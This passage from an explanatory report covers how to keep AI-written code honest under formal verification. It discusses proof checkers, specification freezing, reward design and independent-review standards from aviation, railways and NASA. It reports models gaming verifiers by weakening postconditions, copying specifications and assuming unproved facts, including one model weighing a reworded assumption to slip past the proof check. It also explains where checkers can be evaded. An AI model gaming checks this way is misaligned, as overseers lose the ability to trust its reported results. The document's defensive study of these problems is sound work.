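In Böving's October 2025 test, Comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check the proof of an Erdős problem, because it also rechecked Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. That is acceptable for a final check but slow for reinforcement learning, where expensive chips may wait while the system checks each batch of proofs. Böving didn't want to add a fast mode, because people would no longer know what a pass from Comparator meant. Rute worried that without any fast tool, developers would train models against weak checks and unknowingly teach them to exploit the weaknesses.

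AXLE offers a faster check that compares a candidate with a separate file of statements. It is faster because it assumes that every declaration went through the kernel in the normal way, an assumption that a determined attacker could violate. Its developers think this is rarely a problem with typical AI-generated proofs.

*SafeVerify*, an independent tool older than Comparator, does recheck the submitted declarations. It compares two compiled files to confirm that the submission contains every theorem and definition in the target, and it applies the same limit on axioms. The user has to isolate the compilation. The documentation recommends a separate scan for some source-level keywords that are hard to detect in a compiled file, including ones that change which code runs. Missing one of those matters more for verified programs than for pure mathematics, because a proof about a program is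 of little use if the computer runs different code.

*h1* (2026), a study of AI theorem proving, used SafeVerify because it lets an AI settle a conjecture by proving either the statement or its negation, and because the researchers' computers did not support Comparator's sandbox. *OEIS Open* (2026) used both tools to check AI submissions for 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 according to SafeVerify and 144 according to Comparator. Comparator rejected submissions for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had run out of resources to check. The choice of checker therefore had little effect on the score, but results on ordinary submissions provide little evidence of how either tool would withstand a deliberate attack.

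### Definition holes

In the challenge above, `largest` is a definition hole, Comparator's term for a definition that the solver has to supply. Any challenge in which the AI writes the program contains one. Comparator checks that the new definition has the right name and type, uses no forbidden axioms and passes the kernel. Whether the definition behaves as intended depends on how tightly the theorem constrains it.

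One example in the documentation has a hole for a number called `large` and a theorem that `large` exceeds 37. A solver can fill the hole with 38, which is a good answer. Another example concerns whether the Riemann hypothesis, a statement connected with the distribution of prime numbers, is true. The hole is a proposition named `ChallengeSolution`, and the theorem states that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when `ChallengeSolution` holds. The challenge's author wants the solver to fill the hole with "true" or "false" and prove that the choice is right.

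But the solver can define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself. The theorem then states that the hypothesis is true if and only if it is true, which has a trivial one-step proof. Comparator is correct to accept this, because the definition has the right type and the theorem is true. The theorem constrains only whether the answer is true or false, not whether it is informative. The documentation therefore requires another reviewer, possibly a person, to check every solution that fills a definition hole. Similarly, a program can pass by copying its specification.

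Sometimes the specification owner can remove the hole. Adamczewski and Bloom had the AI prove either a fixed conjecture or its negation, so it had no answer to write itself. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem needed a different approach because it asks for a number: the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number. A specification owner can't do this for a program, because there are too many possible programs to list.

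### Freezing the problem before anyone solves it

ATLAS keeps the specification fixed by dividing the work into stages. It starts with Python solutions to programming-contest problems. A model first writes a Dafny contract, which consists of the function's signature, preconditions, postconditions and tests. The pipeline then freezes the contract, and a model writes the implementation and proof. Bakšys and colleagues call this "problem freezing" and compare it to mathematics, where nobody may change a theorem halfway through its proof. They also worried about specification strength because postconditions tended to become weaker when models corrected errors in a specification over several rounds.

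The later check requires every function to keep exactly its original preconditions and at least its original postconditions. It allows extra postconditions because, unlike extra preconditions, they would not weaken the contract.

Bakšys and colleagues describe three final checks: this comparison, full verification and a run of the tests. None directly compares the bodies of helper functions, although a specification can depend on them. In the paper's palindrome example, the helper has a postcondition that restates its definition, so a changed definition would fail verification. Only the tests and the other contracts would protect a helper without such a postcondition.

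Because an AI writes the contract, the pipeline also tests how strong the contract is before freezing it. For the palindrome function and the input "aba", one test checks that the contract allows the correct answer, "true". Another checks whether it also allows "false", which would mean it is too weak. Without these checks, ATLAS produced a program for recognising arithmetic progressions that had no postcondition.

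ATLAS produced 2,751 verified programs from a collection of 12,800 problems. Its success rate fell from 47.1 per cent on easy problems to 19.9 per cent on the hardest. Bakšys and colleagues used the results to train a small open model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B. The share of problems the model solved within five attempts rose from 15.8 to 65.8 per cent on DafnySynthesis, a benchmark of writing verified programs from scratch. That share rose to only 58.4 per cent with training data made without the strength checks. The checks made almost no difference on DafnyBench, where the specification is given and the model adds only proof annotations.

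These figures support testing specifications for strength. They provide less evidence about freezing specifications, because the study did not include a version of the pipeline without freezing.

### Recovering the specification from the submission

The training environment in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* lets a model submit a whole program, then extracts the specification and compares it with the original. The comparison covers preconditions, postconditions, function signatures, the types they mention and the expressions that show a program will stop. It uses the parsed content of each clause, so a model can change the layout and comments or reorder independent clauses. The check fails if the model adds, removes or changes any clause. This is stricter than ATLAS, which accepts extra postconditions.

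A second check looks for constructs that tell the verifier to accept something without proof. The study describes this check as weaker than the specification check, which has a known original to compare against. The proof check relies on a list of forbidden constructs for each language, so it misses any that the list omits. Comparator's axiom check avoids part of this problem by allowing only listed axioms.

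The environment turns the results into a score, and training pushes the model towards higher scores:

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| Full proof, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| Result assumed instead of proved | −2 or lower |

Partial credit depends on how many of the required proof obligations the verifier can prove. The environment counts the required obligations before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by setting itself easier ones. Honest work scores best, but altering the specification still scores better than submitting nothing.

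Training raised the success rate of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent on unseen DafnyBench problems where the model had to write both code and proof. On SWE-Proof, the collection of specifications for real Python issues, the rate rose from 56.3 to 100 per cent. Submissions that failed either integrity check fell to nearly zero on DafnyBench and 0.4 per cent on SWE-Proof. The study did not include a model trained without these checks, so it doesn't show how much tampering they prevented. The figures also exclude any evasion that the proof check's list does not cover.

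### Separate files in SPARK

A SPARK program declares its functions and their contracts in an interface file and puts the code in a separate body file. GNATprove checks the body against the interface. The specification's owner can therefore keep control of the interface file and let the AI write only the body, which makes it easy to see whether the AI has changed the specification. SPARK does not control who edits which file, so the owner still needs to set file permissions or compare the interface with a trusted copy.

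mmapped.blog's experiment with fast exponentiation shows how much an interface can contain. Claude wrote both files, so the experiment tested whether the division helped a reviewer, not whether it prevented tampering. In the first version, the postcondition required the result to equal `Base ** Exp`, using SPARK's built-in power operator. The second replaced the operator with a recursive function defined in the interface, which gave the reviewer another definition to check. The third worked for any type with a suitable multiplication, and its interface declared as axioms that the multiplication is associative and has an identity element. The verifier takes these for granted, so they need as much scrutiny as the postcondition.

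The essay's author would read the interface and only glance at the body to check that the agent had not cheated. The first attempt at that body was more than 130 lines long, and starting over reduced it to 50. A glance might be enough for 50 lines, but not for the tens of thousands that Philipp's agents wrote. At that scale, the owner needs an automatic check of the body as well as a locked interface.

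### Errors that were there from the start

All of these tools keep a specification fixed whether or not it is correct. Rute predicted that a large share of challenges would contain mistakes, and the five defective statements in OEIS Open are examples. The reinforcement-learning study also included a contract that no program could satisfy. The model identified the problem, assumed the missing fact and passed the verifier. The proof check detected the assumption, and the model then considered whether a differently worded one would pass. Penalizing the assumption was right, but no honest solution was possible unless the contract was corrected.

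People therefore have to examine the statement before they lock it. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 statements from an existing public library and generated the other 18 with an automatic translation pipeline. Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, checked each generated statement against the original. Böving warned against deriving a challenge automatically from an untrusted AI's solution, because Comparator's guarantee depends entirely on the challenge being correct.

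For a proof that never had a challenge, Rute suggested that someone restate the theorem without relying on the solution, then use the existing proof to prove the new statement. If the original theorem was weaker than intended, this may fail and reveal the weakness.

An owner who later finds a mistake in the specification also needs a controlled way to correct it. Lean Eval gives each problem statement a revision number, and its submission service takes the current revision from a protected catalogue, so a solver can't submit against an older and perhaps easier version.

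## Whether a specification can be finished before the program

Locking a specification before an AI starts work assumes that somebody can finish it by then. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) argued that this is unrealistic because specification and implementation have to overlap. They were responding to claims made shortly before that specification should be complete before implementation begins, and they gave two reasons for the overlap.

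One reason a specification may have to change during programming is that the available technology may not be able to do what it requires. An example is a stack, a store in which the last item added is the first one removed. In theory, a stack can grow forever. If the programmers keep it in an array with 1,000 places, there is no room for the 1,001st item, and the specification has to change to include a limit.

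The other reason is that implementation choices suggest improvements to the specification. A programmer who needs a search command for a text editor may reuse an existing pattern-matching routine. If that routine supports wild cards, it makes sense to add them to the specification. Swartout and Balzer develop both points using the example of a controller for a package router.

Both kinds of change cause trouble for a locked specification. The obvious correction for the stack is to add a precondition that the stack is not full. But narrowing a precondition is also a way to weaken a specification dishonestly, and a tool that compares the old text with the new cannot distinguish a correction from a dishonest weakening. Adding wild cards makes the specification neither weaker nor stronger. A search for `a*c` used to find only those three characters and must now find "abc" as well, so neither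 the old program nor the new one satisfies both specifications.

Programmers still raise this objection about AI coding. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) quotes Kent Beck, who defined the Extreme Programming method, as finding it "bizarre" to assume that nobody will learn anything during implementation that would change the specification. Fowler agrees, and thinks AI is most useful when it speeds up this learning.

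### Whether a property needs a program to be about

A more radical objection is that nobody can write a property independently of the program, because a property describes the program's observable behaviour. For example, "No customer can spend the same money twice" means little until somebody decides which operations count as spending and what record they leave.

A specification does need a vocabulary, as the objection says, but an interface can supply it without finished code. An interface lists the operations that outsiders can call, with their inputs and outputs, and people can agree on one before anybody writes the code behind it. Whoever wrote the largest-element specification had to know that the function takes a list and returns an integer, but not whether it loops through the list or sorts it.

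Gabriella Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) that a sufficiently detailed specification is itself code, so its owner has already done the programmer's job. Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI publishes Symphony's specification and invites people to have an agent build the program from it in any language. The specification contains lists of database fields, formulas for retry delays and long passages of pseudocode, and is a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. When Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build a Haskell version from it, the program had several bugs. Even after fixes, it made no progress on a test task that asked only for an empty code repository.

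This was a single attempt, and Symphony's specification is in prose, so no verifier could check the code against it. The failure is therefore weak evidence about formal specifications. Gonzalez's point about labour is harder to dismiss, because an owner who has to settle every detail saves little work by delegating the rest.

*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* replies that a specification corresponds to a set of programs, and code is one member of that set. A customer who wants a web page that converts miles to kilometres may not care whether it multiplies by 1.61 or 1.609. If the customer would be happy with any program in the set, the specification is detailed enough.

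Even a specification that looks like code can leave important choices open. Pavel Panchekha, who works on formal specifications of web page layouts, uses the Fibonacci numbers as an example. The first two are 1, and each later number is the sum of the two before it. A programmer could copy that definition almost word for word into a recursive function, but computing the number at position 50, counting from zero, would take about 40 billion function calls. A loop that stores the last two numbers needs 49 additions. Both programs satisfy the same specification, as do several faster methods based on matrices.

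How much an owner can leave open depends on who will fill the gaps. The essay on converting miles assumes that the implementer acts in good faith, which rules out a converter that also mines cryptocurrency. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* proposes imagining that the owner's biggest competitor may write any program that meets the specification. This harsher test suits an AI that may have learned to seek the verifier's acceptance, but it also makes the specification longer and more open to Gonzalez's objection.

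### Keeping authority while the specification changes

Swartout and Balzer's argument is about when people write the specification, while separation is about who may change it. An owner can write a first version, let the AI start, learn from the result and issue a second version, as long as the AI cannot issue one itself.

In *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, says that teams very rarely know all their requirements at the start of a project. They should therefore keep the specification under version control and revise it repeatedly, while AI agents derive the code from each version. When requirements conflict, people still decide what to give up.

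Most of the specifications Brooker describes are written in words and only rarely include exact statements in a language such as Lean. Formal proof makes each revision harder, because a small change to a postcondition can invalidate a long proof. An owner who revises after seeing the code may also copy its behaviour into the specification, as the models in Wang and colleagues' study sometimes did. The owner often learns about a problem only from the AI, which may benefit from the change it proposes.

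### Agreeing on the interface first

A team can reduce the number of revisions by specifying only behavior visible from outside the code. For example, the specification's owner could write from the start that adding an item to a stack either succeeds or returns a "full" signal and changes nothing, instead of promising that the stack never fills up. Programmers can then choose an array or some other structure without asking for a change to the specification.

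The drawback is that a stack that always returns "full" now meets the specification. The owner can rule that out by requiring success whenever the stack holds fewer than *N* items. If the AI may choose *N*, it can choose zero, so the owner has to set a minimum, perhaps 1,000. To pick a sensible minimum, the owner needs to know something about the machine and the application, which brings back some of the overlap that the interface was meant to remove.

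Some systems have no agreed boundary. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that applies formal methods for clients, lists traits that useful formal specifications often share, including a clear line between the inside and outside of the system, agreement between designers and users, and stability when the system changes. Compilers and cryptographic libraries have these traits, but Galois thinks most software does not. When its staff ask clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour, the clients have often never considered the case.

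PDF has a well-maintained written standard but still proved too hard to specify precisely. Users blame the reader program when a file won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does it slightly differently. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF as part of a US defence research project. The result neither matched how existing readers behave nor defined how they should.

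A fixed interface also leaves out behaviour that nobody promised but users rely on. If a program happens to return its results in alphabetical order, other people's software may come to depend on that. A new version can then be proved to meet its specification and still break that software. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* concedes the problem and replies mainly that undocumented features are bad, which doesn't help users who depend on them.

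### Approving one level at a time

Under stepwise refinement, which dates from the 1970s, the owner starts with a broad specification and adds detail in stages. Every program that meets a more detailed specification must also meet the one above it. The owner can approve each level before the AI starts on the next, so nobody has to settle everything at once.

This works well when the broadest goal is impossible to formalise. Panchekha describes a project to verify the control software for a neutron therapy machine at the University of Washington. Nobody can prove that the machine cures cancer. But its designers had decided when the beam should turn on and off, and the team could specify that behaviour and prove that the software implemented it.

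If the top level is formal and complete, and there is a proof that the finished program meets it, the owner's approval of the lower levels matters less, because a mistake in an internal specification that affects the result will normally break the proof. Approval matters more where the top level is vague, as in the neutron therapy case, because only human judgement connects the levels. The owner must then judge several documents instead of one, and Panchekha points out that a lower level may only move the problem elsewhere. Instructions such as "come up with a data structure to represent X" are also hard to state in a simple logic.

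The owner also can't make either of Swartout and Balzer's changes by refinement. A stack with 1,000 places is not a more detailed version of an unlimited stack, since it fails the original specification on the 1,001st item. Wild cards change what an existing search has to find. In both cases the owner has to revise the top level and check every level below it again.

### An online bank specified in ordinary mathematics

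In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), Farchi of IBM Research tried to put the specification first in a small banking project. Farchi wrote the specification in English with some mathematical notation. ChatGPT reviewed it, drafted proofs and wrote Python code that Farchi did not inspect line by line. Each account belongs to one user and has a balance. A transfer moves an amount from one account to another if the first holds enough money, and otherwise does nothing.

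The central property was that transfers never change the total amount of money. When Farchi asked ChatGPT to prove it, several ambiguities emerged. For example, the formula added up the accounts instead of their balances, and the property had to hold for any set of accounts, not only the six in the simulation. The proof is short because a transfer lowers one balance by *f*, raises another by *f*, and leaves the rest unchanged.

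Farchi then added scheduled and recurring transfers. The program grew from 106 to 265 lines, but the conservation of money property and its proof still applied, because scheduling a transfer moves no money until its date arrives. This is good evidence that an owner can settle some properties early. The rest of the specification had to change to include a clock and a list of scheduled transfers. Conservation of money is also a weak requirement on its own, because a bank that ignored every request would satisfy it.

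Farchi's method calls for precise contracts before the code, written in Z, a specification notation based on set theory. Farchi reports that ChatGPT instead produced them after the code, and recommends the prescribed order for future work. On review, Farchi noticed that the first Z contracts did not require the debited account to belong to the user named in the transfer. The proof could not have revealed this omission, because stealing money from another customer leaves the total amount of money unchanged.

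Another gap seems to remain, because the specification does not require the two accounts in a transfer to be different. If a customer transfers 30 from an account holding 100 to that same account, the published lemma requires the new balance to be both 70 and 130. A program that subtracts 30 and then adds it back would leave 100, which is surely what the customer expects. A program that calculates both new balances first and then stores them in turn would leave 130 and create money.

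Farchi did have the program compare the totals before and after each transfer, which would catch that error if such a transfer occurred. ChatGPT also proposed the list of situations the simulation should cover and wrote the code that reported 100 per cent coverage. Farchi judged the list adequate, but ChatGPT had still drafted the standard for testing its own work and measured the result.

The study reports two larger limits. No proof connects the Python code to the specification, so the mathematics covers only the design, and the run-time checks cover the code only in the cases that occurred. The same person also wrote the specification and judged whether the program was correct. The study therefore shows that one person can work productively from a specification, but it doesn't test whether separate ownership catches more mistakes.

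### A request to change the bank's specification

Farchi left one requirement for future work, that an account must hold enough money before a scheduled payment falls due. Suppose the owner adds this requirement, and the AI reports that no program can meet it and asks the owner to drop it. The requirement may be wrong, or the AI may have given up too early.

The owner's best response is to ask for a case that no program could handle. Here the AI can offer the case of an account that starts with 50 and receives no other money. The last column shows an alternative rule, under which the bank reserves money for planned transfers.

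| Stage | Event | Balance under the existing rule | Balance with reserved money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer plans a transfer of 50 for stage 3 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | Customer asks to send 50 elsewhere at once | 0 | 50 (request refused) |
| 3 | Planned transfer falls due | 0 (payment fails) | 0 (payment made) |

The existing specification requires the transfer at stage 2 to go through, because the account holds enough money. The new requirement therefore conflicts with an old one, and the owner can confirm this without reading any code. But the owner can't tell from the conflict alone which requirement should change.

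Reserving money for planned transfers would resolve this. Let *B* be an account's balance and *R* the total of its planned outgoing transfers. The bank allows an immediate transfer of *f* only if *B* − *f* ≥ *R*, and accepts a new planned transfer of *f* only if *B* ≥ *R* + *f*. When a planned transfer goes out, *B* and *R* both fall by *f*. *B* therefore never drops below *R*, so the money is always there on the due date. For single planned transfers, the AI gave up too early. However, this solution required changing the old rule so that customers couldn't spend money they had set aside, and only the owner could make that decision.

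The AI was right about transfers that repeat indefinitely. To guarantee them, the bank would have to reserve an unlimited sum, and it can't control the customer's income. The owner has to accept a weaker promise, such as a warning before the payment date.

Often the AI will have no such case, only failed proof attempts, which are poor evidence that a requirement is impossible. In Wang and colleagues' diamond-counting task, the proof failed although the program was correct, so an owner who had relaxed the step-by-step rule would have needlessly weakened a correct specification.

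The owner can instead allow more computing time, suggest a line of proof or give the task to a different AI. If all of that fails, the owner must decide whether to change the requirement, with no proof that it can or cannot be met. Keeping an impossible requirement is also risky because it leaves the AI with no honest way to succeed, as happened in the reinforcement-learning study.

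## Independent verification and separation of duties in safety-critical engineering

The owner in the bank example can refuse the AI's request because the AI cannot change the specification itself. Accountants, aircraft makers and railway engineers have long divided authority in similar ways, and their rules are more precise than a general instruction to have someone else check the work.

### Two people for one payment

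Separation of duties means that no one can complete a sensitive act alone. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson describe how a company applies it to a purchase. One employee authorises the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises payment. Someone who did all four jobs could pay a fictitious company for goods that never arrived.

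Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had stated the idea more generally in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because different people can hold the keys, and then no single accident or breach of trust will open it.

Clark and Wilson extend the rule to software. Whoever certifies a program for changing the company's accounts may not run it on the real accounts. A specification owner and a proof engineer divide their work in the same way.

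The rule fails if the employees conspire, so Clark and Wilson suggest picking them at random. The rule also does little about honest mistakes. If all four employees rely on the same wrong price list, the company will still pay the wrong amount.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Safety engineers want protection from honest mistakes as well as dishonesty. Their general standard for checking systems, software and hardware is IEEE 1012. The requirements in the current edition (IEEE, 2024) depend on the integrity level, which reflects how much harm a failure could do.

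Independent verification and validation, or IV&V, is checking by an organisation separate from the developers. Engineers who follow IEEE 1012 distinguish three kinds of independence, which NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* defines as follows:

- **Technical independence:** the people who check the system took no part in developing it, and they form their own understanding of the problem.
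- **Managerial independence:** they belong to a different organisation from the developers and the programme's managers. They decide what to examine, how and when, and they can report their findings without the developers' approval.
- **Financial independence:** a group outside the development organisation controls the budget for the checking, so the developers can't apply pressure by withholding money.

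Technical independence helps guard against misreadings and blind spots. Managerial and financial independence protect a checker who has found a fault from being overruled, rushed or denied funding.

NASA has its own independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme, which serves most of its missions. NASA's handbook page *IV&V Surveillance* explains that a developer's internal checking team isn't enough because the team still partly owns the product and works alongside the engineers who built it. Even for the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, new analysis found problems well after operations had begun.

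The IV&V team works out for itself what the project has promised, starting from concept studies and requirements. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) tells the team to keep three questions in mind throughout: whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it should not, and whether it will respond as expected under adverse conditions. The second question is the most likely to expose a missing condition. In Farchi's bank, a reviewer considering it would have asked whether a customer could move money out of someone else's account.

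An IV&V team is orders of magnitude smaller than the development team, so it can't examine everything. It ranks the system's functions by risk, agrees on a plan with the project and concentrates on the riskiest parts. NASA's safety authority must also agree to the plan. The chief of safety and mission assurance reviews any request to relax the IV&V requirement. According to NASA, this review guards against cutting IV&V back too far.

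The team follows a project from start to finish. According to the Tech Briefs interview *Bill Jackson*, it reports any remaining problems to the project's managers at the last review before a mission, and then separately to NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer. The team advises on the risk, but NASA's managers decide how much to accept.

NASA sometimes lets a contractor hire its own IV&V team. The team then works under contract to the company whose work it checks, which weakens its financial independence, and NASA may hear of its findings only indirectly. NASA therefore sometimes adds a surveillance team to confirm that the IV&V work is happening and that the results reach the people who need them. The surveillance team doesn't normally analyse the software itself.

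### Aircraft software

DO-178C, published in 2011 and still in force, is the main guidance for software on civil aircraft. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* accepts it as a way to satisfy European certification rules if the applicant meets every objective for the software's assurance level. That level depends on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, counts the objectives as follows.

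| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |

Other summaries count 30 objectives that need independence at Level A, but the pattern is the same either way. Level A has only nine more objectives than Level C, but about four times as many that need independence. When a software failure would be more serious, DO-178C mostly keeps the same checks but requires more of them to be done independently.

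The verifier need not work for a different company. Under DO-178C, verification is independent if someone other than the item's developer does it, or if a tool does an equivalent job. This is roughly NASA's technical independence, without the managerial and financial independence. For quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to make sure that problems get corrected.

At Levels A and B, DO-178C requires an independent person to check that the software's high-level requirements comply with those of the whole system, and that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. The first check concerns the specification itself. The same person may write both the requirements and the code, but someone else must check them.

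DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, lets an applicant use proof in place of some reviews and tests, under conditions that correspond closely to the trusted base. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true. The applicant must state and justify every assumption behind the analysis. If engineers have translated a requirement from ordinary language into a formal one, someone must also review the translation and show that it is conservative, so that a proof of the formal statement establishes the original requirement.

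The translation review is aviation's closest equivalent to a rule about specifications for proof. It is meant to catch mistranslations like the one that made the false claim about 3^x = 5 provable. DO-333 still requires some tests on the target computer, because a proof about source code can't show that the hardware and the compiled program behave as assumed in the proof.

### Designer, Verifier, Validator and Assessor on the railways

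CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the European railway software standard also known as EN 50716, gives two reasons for keeping roles independent. Independence makes people in different roles less likely to share a misconception or make the same mistake. It also keeps those who judge safety free of pressure from colleagues, superiors and commercial interests.

The Requirements Manager writes the software's requirements, the Designer turns them into a design, and the Implementer turns the design into code. The Verifier, who is a person and not a program, checks that the output of each phase meets that phase's requirements. The Validator reviews the requirements against the software's intended use, and nobody may release the software without the Validator's authorisation. The Assessor judges whether the finished software is fit for its purpose and whether the people in the other roles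 were competent to produce it.

The rules become stricter with the software's integrity level, which runs from Basic Integrity to safety integrity level (SIL) 4.

| Level | Who must be separate |
|---|---|
| All levels | The Verifier and Validator may not be the Requirements Manager, Designer or Implementer. The Validator may not be the Project Manager, and may neither supervise nor report to the people who wrote the requirements, design or code. |
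| SIL 1 and above | Nobody may test a component that they specified, designed or implemented. An Assessor from outside the project team must examine the software. |
| SIL 3 and 4 | The Validator may not report to the Project Manager. If a Validator also does the Verifier's work, another Validator must review it. |

The Assessor may work for the supplier, the customer or a third party, as long as they are organisationally independent of the project. They need not be financially independent in NASA's sense.

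At every level, the railway standard lets one person hold any combination of roles that it does not forbid, so the same engineer may be Requirements Manager, Designer and Implementer. Like DO-178C, it allows one person to specify and build a program, and relies on others to judge both the specification and the result. It therefore supports independent review of an AI's specification more directly than it supports a ban on the AI writing one.

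CENELEC also gives formal proof a limited role. It highly recommends proof of components at SIL 3 and 4, but every approved combination of techniques at those levels includes testing. The introduction says there is no known way to prove complex safety-related software free of faults, especially faults in specification and design.

### Cleanroom and the evidence that independence finds faults

Cleanroom software engineering, which Harlan Mills and colleagues developed at IBM in the 1980s, separated specification from implementation. The name comes from the cleanrooms used to make computer chips, where manufacturers try to keep dirt out instead of cleaning it off afterwards.

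A specification team precisely described what the software had to do and how people were likely to use it. A development team then wrote the code in small increments and argued in group reviews that each piece met its specification. Only a separate certification team, not the developers, ran the programs, using inputs chosen at random to match the expected pattern of use. Because the inputs were a statistical sample, the team could estimate how long the software would run between failures.

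Its users reported good results. IBM's COBOL Structuring Facility, a product of about 85,000 lines that reorganises old programs, had 3.4 errors per thousand lines in testing, counted from the first time anybody ran the code. Customers found seven minor errors in the first three years. But these figures come from the method's own developers, and IBM didn't also build the product by conventional means for comparison.

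In *Cleanroom Software Development: An Empirical Evaluation* (1987), Richard Selby, Victor Basili and Terry Baker reported a controlled comparison of Cleanroom and conventional development. Fifteen three-person teams at the University of Maryland each built the same system, in 800 to 2,300 lines. Ten teams used Cleanroom and five used conventional methods. The Cleanroom teams' programs met the requirements more completely and passed a higher share of tests that simulated real use. All ten Cleanroom teams made every scheduled delivery, compared with two of the five others.

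The experiment supports Cleanroom as a whole, but it can't isolate the effect of independence. The Cleanroom teams also reviewed their code more formally and developed it without running it, and either change could account for the difference. The programs were also tiny by industrial standards.

NASA's experience has the opposite weakness. It comes from large, real systems but offers no comparison. NASA supports its case for IV&V by citing problems that outsiders found in the Shuttle and the space station, but it doesn't count them. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because IV&V teams look where they expect the most trouble. They also bring new tools and extra hours, and a second team inside the development organisation might have found some of the same faults with the same tools and time.

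There is thus good reason to believe that a second look finds more faults, but much less evidence about how much the second person's independence contributes. The benefit of independence is also limited, because programmers who work separately still make some of the same mistakes.

### When the developer is a model

Aircraft makers already use AI to write software. Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025) describes an engineer whose AI assistant produces in moments work that used to take days. The rules on independence assume human developers, and some of those rules apply to a model better than others.

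NASA defines a software developer as "a person or thing", which could include an AI model. CENELEC allows only a person, group or organisation to hold a role, and the supplier must record the names of the people involved and keep evidence of their competence. On a railway project, a model can therefore be only a tool used by a human Implementer.

A tool whose output can end up in the executable code belongs to the strictest class, T3. The usual example is a compiler, but a model that writes code also fits the definition. From SIL 1 upwards, the supplier needs evidence that the tool's output is correct or that something will detect its failures.

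A record of successful use is one way to justify relying on a tool, but it suits compilers better than models. Each new version of a tool needs its own justification. The supplier can reuse evidence from the old version only by showing that the new one is unlikely to contain serious new faults, for example by identifying what has changed. A compiler's developers can list the lines they edited, but retraining a model changes parameters throughout it. An engineer could not tell from a list of those changes which of the model's behaviors had changed.

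Another way is to have a second tool check the output, provided it works on different principles. CENELEC gives the example of a program that checks whether a layout obeys the rules for positioning balises, the devices on the track that send data to passing trains. A tool that checks an AI's proof fits this description well, because it applies fixed logical rules. But it checks only the step from specification to code, so the human Verifier and Validator would still have to judge the specification.

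DO-178C leads to a similar conclusion. A person who checks a model's code is plainly someone other than its developer. If a second AI checks the code and nobody reviews its result, that AI is a tool replacing a human check, so the applicant must qualify it by producing evidence that it does the job reliably. This evidence is much easier to produce for a small proof checker with a defined task than for a language model.

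### Whether a second session of the same model is independent

Suppose one session of a model writes a program and its specification, and a fresh session of the same model reviews them. The second session took no part in the work and has not seen the first one's reasoning, so it has technical independence on a literal reading of the term.

Using a second session of the same model as the reviewer falls short of the purpose of independence. CENELEC wants independent roles so that people don't share misconceptions, but the two sessions share the same training. If one session wrongly treats FrodoKEM as always packing two bits into each number, the reviewing session may well do the same. A fresh session can still catch slips, such as an accidentally omitted condition, but it is much less likely to catch a misunderstanding. The two sessions also don't count as diverse tools, because they work on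 the same principles.

Managerial and financial independence are easier to arrange, because they depend on the set-up, not the model. The reviewing session lacks managerial independence if the developing agent writes its instructions, chooses which files it sees or can discard its findings. A person outside the development team can control the instructions, files and findings instead. The equivalent of financial independence is a budget of computing time that the developing agent can't cut. These arrangements would keep a developing agent from steering its reviewer, but they wouldn't remove a bias that both sessions share from training, such as a preference for statements that are easy to prove.

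Vempaty and colleagues split the work between agents running on one model, and many poor specifications got through. By contrast, official test data and another group's software exposed the faults in Philipp's cryptographic code. A model from a different company would probably be a better reviewer than a second session of the same model, but how much better depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

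### What standards bodies have said about AI-written code

Most of the AI provisions in the railway standard concern AI inside the product, such as a neural network that recognises obstacles. One table advises against AI and machine learning in the architecture of software at SIL 1 and above, and some readers evidently thought this covered AI tools too. EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body about a draft amendment, says that the table is mainly about the design of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. The amendment is to add guidance on such tools but leave the technical requirements unchanged, so an AI tool that writes railway code will still have to meet the existing rules for support tools, which were written with compilers in mind.

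According to the tool vendor Parasoft, MISRA relaxes some of its widely used C and C++ coding rules for code from conventional generators, which always produce the same output from the same model of a system. Language models don't guarantee this, so MISRA holds their code to the same standards as human-written code. eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* reports that the 2025 edition moved the rules for generated code into a separate document, which covers code that no human reads or modifies. By MISRA's reasoning, AI-written code would not qualify for the relaxed rules even if people stopped reading it.

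The US Department of Defense (DoD) asks its software teams to ensure traceability, perform validation, and keep a record that auditors can follow when they use AI-generated code. None of these texts requires a different party to write the specification. They call for the checks that human-written code already needs, sometimes with extra scrutiny.

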